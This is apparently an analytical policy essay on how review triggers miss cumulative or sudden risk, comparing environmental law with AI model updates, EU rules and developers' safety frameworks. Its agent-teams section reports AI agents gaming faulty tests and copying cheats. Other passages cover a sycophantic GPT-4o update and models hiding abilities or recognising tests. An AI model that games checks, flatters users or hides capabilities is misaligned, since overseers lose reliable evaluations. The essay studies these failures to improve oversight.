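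The US Forest Service created a categorical exclusion in 2003 for clearing vegetation that could feed a wildfire. Each project could thin up to 1,000 acres or burn up to 4,500. The agency had surveyed 2,500 projects covering 2.5 million acres over two years and said they were a reasonable guide to future use, which implies more than 1.2 million acres a year.

In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the exclusion was unlawful. The Forest Service conceded that it had never analysed the cumulative impact of the exclusion as a whole. It planned to consider impacts project by project, but the judges held that this could miss other excluded projects in the same watershed or habitat.

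In the agency's own data, work at 74 of the surveyed projects had caused temporary erosion, sterilised patches of soil or put sediment into water. The agency dismissed these effects as "localized, temporary, and of minor magnitude". The judges answered that this was exactly why it had to consider them together, since the combined effects of several projects close to one another would no longer be local or minor. The Eldorado National Forest in California alone had at least 15 such projects planned, covering more than 8,000 acres.

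The Forest Service had a serious reason to hurry, since fires in 2000 had burned more than 8.4 million acres. The benefits of clearing also add up across projects, just as its damage does. But the judges wanted only one analysis of the whole programme, with some numbers in it, which is little work for a policy on this scale. They didn't ask for a full review of every project, or even an environmental impact statement for the exclusion.

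### A narrower rule since 2025

The *Bosworth* judges relied on the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which allowed an exclusion only for actions without significant effects "individually or cumulatively". An agency had to count the effects of other people's projects too. Those regulations lapsed in April 2025, and the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*, a case about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah, seven weeks later. The justices ruled 8–0 that the approving agency did not have to study drilling or refining at either end of the line, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

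*After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) argues that agencies can now divide up a project's effects according to who regulates them. This could have the same result as a developer dividing up the project. A commentary published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers suggests that the ruling presumably also applies to environmental assessments. If so, it changes what officials consider both when they screen a project and in the full review.

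The ruling didn't specifically address cumulative impacts, and agencies can still lose on them. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of 44 later decisions, found that agencies won more than 80% of the time but remained vulnerable if they ignored obviously adjacent projects or skipped the cumulative analysis. The firm expects this risk to shrink as courts begin applying the agencies' new procedures, many of which no longer require a separate cumulative analysis. The Department of the Interior dropped its requirement in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

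The narrower rule has a good argument behind it, but if every agency leaves out what the others regulate, nobody adds up the total. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result for her own reasons, wrote that an agency needs to consider only information it could act on. Railway regulators can't close an oil well, so a long study of drilling would delay the railway and change little else. This argument is much weaker where one agency approves all the projects, as the Forest Service did.

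### Ten updates and no review

AI developers update their models often, and whether an update triggers a review depends largely on the baseline, the earlier model against which they measure each change. Suppose a developer promises a full review whenever a new version has at least four times the effective compute of its baseline. It then releases ten updates, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before.

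| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 5th | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 6th | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 10th | 1.3 times | 13.8 times |

If the baseline resets with every release, the developer compares each update only with the previous version. The increase in effective compute is never more than 1.3 times, so the developer never does a full review, even though the tenth update has 13.8 times the effective compute of the model that reviewers last examined. If the baseline stays at the last fully reviewed model, the sixth update triggers a review.

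If each update multiplies effective compute by g, a fixed baseline triggers a review at the first update n for which gⁿ is at least 4. When each update is 1.1 times, that is the fifteenth update. Smaller updates delay the review but can't prevent it. If the baseline resets after every update, however, no review is triggered as long as each update is smaller than fourfold.

Safety test scores can drift in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the developer accepts any update that scores at most one percentage point below the previous version. After ten updates that all pass, the model may refuse only 88%. It would then answer 12% of dangerous requests instead of 2%, six times as many.

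The European Union handles a developer's own updates fairly well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. If a provider pretrains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5×10²⁴ in small updates, it must count both, and the total passes the threshold of 10²⁵. Above that threshold, it must assess systemic risks continuously. But the guidelines accept estimates that are off by as much as 30%. A single 1.3-fold increase could fall within that margin, which is another reason to measure from a fixed point.

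### The update that flattered people

Small changes added up to a problem in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and measuring compute would not have helped to catch it. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and they began restoring the old version the next day.

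OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company builds such updates by testing many minor adjustments separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

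OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update", so it didn't announce the release in advance. It ran its tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only on potentially frontier models. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and no test in the release process measured flattery. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the company released the update prematurely.

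OpenAI did evaluate the combined model as a whole, but its tests didn't measure what had changed. A fixed baseline would have helped only if someone had also compared how readily the old and new versions agreed with users. OpenAI has since decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, and concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

### When someone else modifies the model

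The Commission treats outside companies more leniently than the original developer. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

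The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify an AI model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Exempting the rest makes sense because many companies fine-tune models for tasks like answering customers' emails, and complying with the full set of provider duties could easily cost more than the product earns. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications now use a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider, but it expects more to do so as companies use more compute.

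The rule doesn't specify how to treat a chain of modifications. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, so a modifier must use more than a third of that, 1×10²⁵, to become a provider. Three companies then modify the model in turn, each adding 0.9×10²⁵. Together they add 2.7×10²⁵, or 90% of the original compute, but if each counts only its own work, none becomes a provider. The Commission could still argue that the final model has changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the chain.

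A third of the original compute is also a lot of training. Post-training can improve a model far more than you would expect from its share of compute, so one modifier could make a large difference while using much less than a third.

### One harmless system in two hundred offices

Total harm can also grow without any change to the model, as more offices use it. Suppose a program converts handwritten letters into text for a government office, a narrow procedural task of the sort that Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt. If the program garbles one letter in 200, an office that receives 2,000 letters a year gets ten bad ones, and an officer there could reasonably rate the risk as low. If 200 such offices buy the program, it garbles 2,000 letters a year, even though each officer was right to expect only ten in their own office.

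The copies also fail together. Suppose a man with unusual handwriting writes to five offices, and each office's software has a one in ten chance of misreading him. If the offices use different programs that fail independently, the chance that all five misread him is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same program, and every copy makes the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each office's error rate is the same in both cases, so no office could discover the difference by testing its own software.

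Use can also grow without a new purchase when staff give an existing system more work. As in the Irish sheep case, nobody submits an application. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's "reach", and the Commission can designate a model because of its impact, but only if it is a general-purpose model with an impact comparable to that of the most advanced ones. A program that reads letters is very unlikely to qualify.

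### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

In the cases so far, the total risk has been roughly the sum of the individual risks. But when AI agents work together, each one can change how the others behave, so testing them separately gives the wrong answer even if the tests are good.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

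Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which software labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A reviewer who extrapolated from the single-agent test would expect about one agent to cheat in a team of 16. If every agent had seen an accepted cheat, about 15 would cheat.

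Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated. This suggests that agents were partly learning a method that worked. Agents also seem to have treated acceptance as permission, because a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

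Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Warnings from honest agents held the final share on that problem to 12%.

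These results don't mean that every team of agents will behave badly. All 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the network experiment followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower. The experiments still matter for screening because they show that the same model, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating, can look safe alone and behave badly in a group.

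### What it costs to count the total

Fixing the baseline at the last reviewed model takes the least work of the remedies. In the example with ten updates, it adds one full review, while reviewing every update would add ten. If effective compute triples each year, requiring a review whenever it reaches four times its level at the last review would mean one about every 15 months. The developer has to keep the old model and run the same tests on both versions, which is a modest burden for a company that can afford to train frontier models.

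Regulators who keep running totals need to choose carefully what to add up. The combined compute of a developer's separate models is not very useful, because ten weak models don't make a strong one. It is more useful to add up successive changes to one model, or to count the offices that use one system. American agencies already list many of their AI uses in yearly inventories, so an official could search these for products used by several offices with little effort.

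A total for each developer also has the same weakness as Ireland's forestry rule, because separate companies each start from zero. For modified models, a regulator could require every company in the chain to tell the next how much compute has been added since the original. In the example above, the second company would then know that the total was 1.8×10²⁵ and that it had crossed the threshold. This would be easy for companies that keep records, but hard to enforce against anonymous people who modify open-weight models.

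It would also be somewhat unfair, because the second company would have to do the review although it added no more than the first. Environmental law has the same difficulty when a modest Irish housing scheme exceeds 500 homes only because neighbouring estates are counted with it. Ireland made a related objection in the peat case, arguing that a family cutting turf for its own fire would have to stop if it had to pay for an assessment. Lowering the thresholds only for the most valuable bogs would spare most of these families.

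Reviewing a whole programme lets offices share the cost. Suppose one study of the letter-reading program cost $1.4 million, the median price of a US Department of Energy impact statement. If 200 offices shared it, each would pay $7,000. The reviewers could consider all 400,000 letters a year, and what happens to someone whose letters every office misreads. Approval could cover a set number of offices, so that the supplier would need another review before selling to many more.

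The equivalent for agents is to test them as a team. Vaid recommends running evaluations in which agents can see one another's graded work and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Running 16 agents for three rounds takes 48 sessions per problem instead of one, which is affordable. It is harder to test the teams that customers assemble themselves, with tools and shared records that the model's developer may never see, so customers would have to do some of this testing.

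A programme review can also spread a mistake to every project it covers. The programme review for offshore leasing before the Deepwater Horizon disaster badly underestimated the size of a large spill. If the reviewers of the letter-reading program assumed that staff would check every doubtful letter by hand, their review would apply that assumption to all 200 offices, including those that had already cut the staff.

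## Which triggers can catch a sudden jump in capability?

Comparing each update with the last reviewed model catches slow drift, but a model can also go from harmless to dangerous between two checks. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and orders a full review once a model reaches half the skill level it considers dangerous. If a model is at 40% of the dangerous level at one check and 120% at the next, it becomes dangerous before anyone reviews it.

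A jump is a gain between two checks that is larger than the gate's safety margin, the gap between the level that triggers a review and the dangerous level. Here the dangerous level was twice the trigger level, and capability tripled between checks. Monthly tests would have shown the same progress as steps to about 58%, 83% and 120% of the dangerous level, and the first step would have triggered a review. So whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the testing schedule as well as the model.

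OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or the more severe Critical. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for hacking, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By 7 August, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. A regulator who checked once a year could have missed the whole change.

### How low the alert line has to be

The alert line is the level of ability that triggers a review. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a full review takes two months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, during the review. For the review to finish by the time the ability reaches the danger level, the alert line must be at or below 1 ÷ 1.41, or about 71%, of that level.

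That assumes somebody notices as soon as a model crosses the line. A model may instead cross it the day after a check and keep improving until the next one, so the time between checks counts too:

highest safe alert line ÷ danger level = 2^(−(months between checks + months of review) ÷ doubling time in months)

| Time between checks | Line if development continues during a two-month review | Line if development stops during the review |
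|---|---|---|
| None (constant testing) | 71% | 100% |
| 1 month | 59% | 84% |
| 3 months | 42% | 59% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% |

If a model could become four times as capable between two checks, the line has to be at 25% of the danger level, even if the developer stops all work as soon as it gets the alert. But a low line means more reviews. If capability doubles every four months, models pass the 25% line eight months before they become dangerous, and every new model in those eight months needs a review.

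The line also has to drop when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, and that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster later that year. If a 90% speedup cut a doubling time of four months to 2.1 months, the 71% line would have to drop to 52%.

These percentages only make sense on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of a task. A model that scores 60% on an exam can't double its score. The test also has to measure capability up to the alert line. According to an essay posted by 53AI, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. If the danger level were a 40-hour task, METR could have used an alert line at 25% (10 hours) but would have needed new tasks for one at 71%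 (28 hours).

A trigger set at 71% of the dangerous level also depends on someone deciding what that level is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest starting from a limit on the risk itself, as American aviation does in allowing at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide cases directly, so they would use them to help set capability levels and then rely mainly on those levels. Companies have done little of this work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

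### Counting compute or months

Anthropic used to have two triggers for comprehensive testing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, required this testing if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

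Under Anthropic's definition, a model had four times the effective compute of an older one if it did as well on relevant tests as the older model would have done with four times the training compute. This trigger takes little work to check because the tests are automatic, and it detects better algorithms and data as well as bigger training runs. But it applied to pretrained models, so it missed gains from post-training, better prompting and new tools. Anthropic had no good way to measure those gains, so it also used a trigger based on the number of months that had passed.

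In practice, the two triggers complemented each other, with the six-month rule covering ordinary progress and the fourfold rule covering unusually fast progress. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace a fourfold gain takes almost eight months, so the six-month rule would apply first. The fourfold rule would apply first only if effective compute grew more than 16-fold a year.

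A calendar rule can catch gains from any source without measuring them, but it misses a jump that happens between tests. It also makes staff test models that have barely changed. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. In a review of the first year on that schedule, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer.

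An accurate test every six months can be about as safe as a rushed one every three. If the developer stops work during reviews, testing every six months instead of every three lowers the required line from 59% to 35%. A rushed quarterly test that can read 40% too low would already need a line at about 36% (59% × 0.6).

### Early-warning tests

An inexpensive test of the dangerous ability itself is a more direct measure of potential harm than compute or time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses such tests. It defines "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research, and sets an alert threshold for each level, meant to warn that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

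When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. If the assessors find that a model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, Google may update the threshold. This is reasonable if the test was too easy, but a company in a hurry to release a model could also change the threshold to avoid responding to an alert. Publishing each change with the reasons for it would let outsiders tell whether it was justified.

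Smaller developers can use the same approach. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations. It includes a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds, which come before the thresholds for hazardous abilities.

Early-warning tests give more notice if they score the parts of a task separately. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one. If that chance rises from 80% to 95%, the model's chance of completing the whole attack rises from 11% to 60%. A tester who counts only completed attacks will see a sudden jump, but one who scores each step will see a gradual rise and can set the alert threshold on the per-step success rate.

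These tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

A test score can also be too high if the model saw the answers during training. It may be too low if testers give the model fewer tools or attempts than a determined attacker would, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. A developer can allow for a known error by lowering the alert line. If scores can be 20% too low, for example, a line at 71% has to move to 57%. But if a model might be hiding an ability altogether, the error has no known limit and no alert line is low enough. Reviewers then need evidence besides the score, such as records of what the model does in ordinary work.

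### Capability indices and perplexity

A general index can show that a model has improved a lot even if no test covers the particular danger. One such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that this method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests, and that Anthropic used it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

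Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gain about 0.6 units a year in its framework, as much as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A regulator could require a full review whenever a model is 0.3 units ahead of the last one reviewed. At the average pace, that would mean a review about every six months, and a jump would trigger one sooner. Checking for the 0.3-unit gap would take little extra work, because developers already run most of the benchmarks the framework uses.

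An index dilutes a gain in one field. If a model's score on one hacking test rises from 20% to 90% and its scores on 19 other tests stay the same, the plain average rises by only 3.5 points. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than an average, but a narrow jump could still be hard to see in the overall score.

A simpler measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss if the loss uses natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, and good models don't all soon reach a top score, so an unusually steep fall could warn developers of a jump in capability before they finish the model.

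OpenAI has proposed limits on AI based partly on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than its GPT-4o, although their pretraining losses were almost the same. A company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss by stopping pretraining early and using the saved compute for reinforcement learning.

Perplexity would therefore be a poor choice as the only limit, but it could serve as one trigger among several, since a jump in pretraining is worth knowing about. The tester would have to keep the text secret, because a company that trained on it would get a better score without building a better model. In an agreement meant to restrain capability, a company might prefer a worse score, and deliberately scoring worse would be harder to detect.

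### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer can train small models first and use them to predict how capable a large one will be, before a dangerous model exists. Training three small models with 1%, 3% and 10% of the compute planned for the large one would raise the total compute needed by 14%.

Loss follows a fairly predictable curve as models grow, but dangerous abilities may not. In the ten-step attack, three small models that succeed at 40%, 50% and 60% of the steps would each complete the attack less than 1% of the time, while a large model that succeeds at 90% would complete it 35% of the time. Someone who extrapolated from the small models' completion rates could easily miss this jump.

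Anthropic tried to make forecasts part of its rules. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and its danger thresholds. A year later it reported that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and it switched to informal estimates of how much test results would improve with further training.

Small runs can also provide evidence about behaviour. While its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to check how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't rule out a jump, because the large run may produce abilities that none of the small ones had.

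### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI models start doing much of the research that produces better models, every dangerous ability could improve faster at once. A developer that measures this speed-up may therefore get a warning even about abilities it doesn't test.

Anthropic considers its threshold for such a jump met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as expected and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so in Anthropic's example effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. Someone who checked every six months would then find a ninefold gain each time. If capability grew in proportion to effective compute, they would need an alert line at one-ninth, or 11%, of the danger level.

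Anthropic has revised this threshold several times and admits that it is difficult to put into practice. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged, because there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue. That reasoning holds only while those other factors persist. If a chip shortage is slowing progress, for example, the end of the shortage could let the full speed-up take effect all at once, causing a jump in capability.

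The evidence for this trigger is also inside the companies. The essay posted by 53AI argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development. Google may use information about its own research progress to judge whether a model is near its critical level. It reasons that few outsiders will try harder than Google to get research out of its models. A regulator would need access to the same information, which companies guard closely.

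In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and more subjective. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It is much easier to tell whether a model meets that condition than whether it could replace an employee.

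### What the developers' rules require now

Anthropic replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

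The new rule can cover a jump from any source, including post-training, and it applies to some models that never leave the company. But outsiders can't check whether a gain is "significant" the way they could check the old rule's factor of four if Anthropic published the figures. Anthropic itself had called measuring effective compute an open research question, so the old number was probably less precise than it looked.

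Anthropic's planned response to an alert has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones will determine how fast the technology advances. Whether or not this is right, a company that may continue development during a review needs a lower alert threshold than one that will stop.

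Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, not counting some low-risk releases such as tests with a few trusted users. After each round of post-training on later versions, it checks for large gains over the last version that it fully assessed, so the baseline stays fixed between full assessments. If it finds such gains, it does a new full assessment only if it also believes that they could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels below some of the critical ones to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

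Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model, and OpenAI had to work that out in August 2026.

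### How OpenAI flagged Astra

OpenAI evaluated Astra in early August and decided on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

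Under the "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI acted once it could no longer show that Astra wasn't dangerous, without waiting for proof that it was. This gives the gate an extra margin that grows with uncertainty, because danger is harder to rule out when a test is less precise. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of research jobs were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised more testing before any release.

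In the first tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 more recently published, serious flaws in a web browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

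The confirmation took 25 days. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 15% in that time, so an alert line at 87% of the danger level would have left enough time to confirm the result. But OpenAI had no line between High and Critical, and its models had been at High since February. The alert came in time for the release but possibly too late for development, because Astra may already have been at the danger level and OpenAI's staff were using it internally.

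By the time OpenAI confirmed the result, it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. The safeguards may also mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and stop it, even when the work is unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

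OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring no longer depends on somebody predicting that a particular model will be good at hacking. But OpenAI still has to judge which models are as capable as Sol, and a model that jumps past Sol in the middle of a training run could go unmonitored until somebody tests it.

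## How can a gate catch more without overwhelming its reviewers?

Low alert lines, fixed baselines and running totals all catch more dangerous projects, but they also give reviewers more work. The officials in the earlier example screen 1,000 projects a year and send 60 to full review. Suppose they have enough staff to review 80. If a stricter gate sends 113 to full review each year, the backlog grows by 33 a year. After three years, 99 projects are waiting, and a new one waits about 15 months for its review to start.

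The officials could clear the queue by spending less time on each project. They have 40,000 hours a year, enough for 80 reviews of 500 hours each or 113 reviews of about 354 hours. Suppose a 500-hour review recognises nine in ten of the dangerous projects that reach it. Under the old gate, 12 dangerous projects reached the reviewers, who recognised about 11. If 18 reach them under the new gate but hurried reviewers recognise fewer than six in ten, they will recognise fewer than before. Anthropic went from testing every three months to every six for a similar reason.

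Slow reviews also give people a reason to avoid them. English solar developers capped their projects at 49.9 megawatts to stay out of a slower procedure, and a product team can do something similar by calling a launch a minor update.

### How companies sort thousands of launches

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). That is about ten every working day. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to pick the requirements the launch must meet. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this step.

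Some projects also go to a specialist team. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use". A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team handled more than 450 such cases in the same year, almost a quarter of all it has handled since 2019. These criteria don't depend on a project's size, so a small pilot that ranks patients for treatment would need a review, as would the disability-claims system from earlier.

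Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the steps the team must take to address them. The team then confirms that it has taken those steps. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

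Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents show that Meta was considering automation in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since many decisions about a teenager's account are trivial.

American federal agencies exclude about 95% of their projects from closer review, so a 90% rate isn't alarming in itself. At Meta's volume, people would review about 180 projects a month and software would handle the other 1,620. If one in 200 of the projects left to software were dangerous, about eight a month would be released without human review.

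Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, because people can only do so much. She also said that people must check the system. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who uses a product and in what setting. As with the letter-reading program, an automated reviewer that misjudges one project will probably misjudge every project of that kind.

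Meta has since gone further, cutting more than 100 jobs in its risk team in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Shibu reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) that Meta said technology could now handle routine processes. In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance officer, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts "are double checking for accuracy". He doesn't say whether they check every case or only a sample. If they check every case, the AI mostly saves them paperwork, but if they check only a sample, the AI is the gate, and how much anyone knows about its misses depends on the size of the sample.

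### A short second look at everything below the line

Ireland uses people for its second look. When a project is below the threshold and comes without an assessment report, the planning authority does a "preliminary examination" of at least its nature, size or location. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025), a law firm's study for the Irish planning regulator, describes three possible outcomes:

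- If the authority sees no real likelihood of significant effects, the project needs no assessment.
- If it has significant and realistic doubt, the developer must supply more information for a formal screening decision.
- If it sees a real likelihood of significant effects, the developer must write a full report.

The formal screening decision answers the same question in more depth. The short version exists because formal screening of every small project seemed wasteful.

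In the 1,000-project example, the first gate passes 940 projects, 8 of them dangerous. Suppose a second look at those 940 catches 75% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would catch 6 of the 8 dangerous projects and flag about 47 of the 932 safe ones, adding about 53 full reviews.

| | First gate only | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 60 | 113 |
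| Dangerous projects sent to review | 12 | 18 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 8 | 2 |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 10% |
| False-omission rate | 0.85% | 0.23% |

At $1.4 million per review, the 53 extra reviews cost about $74 million, or $12 million for each additional dangerous project found. Reviewing all 940 projects would cost $165 million for each additional dangerous project found. The looks cost little, so nearly all the added cost comes from reviewing safe projects that officials flag by mistake. If officials wrongly flagged 1% of the safe projects, they would add only about 15 reviews. At 20%, they would add 192, which is more than the reviewers could handle.

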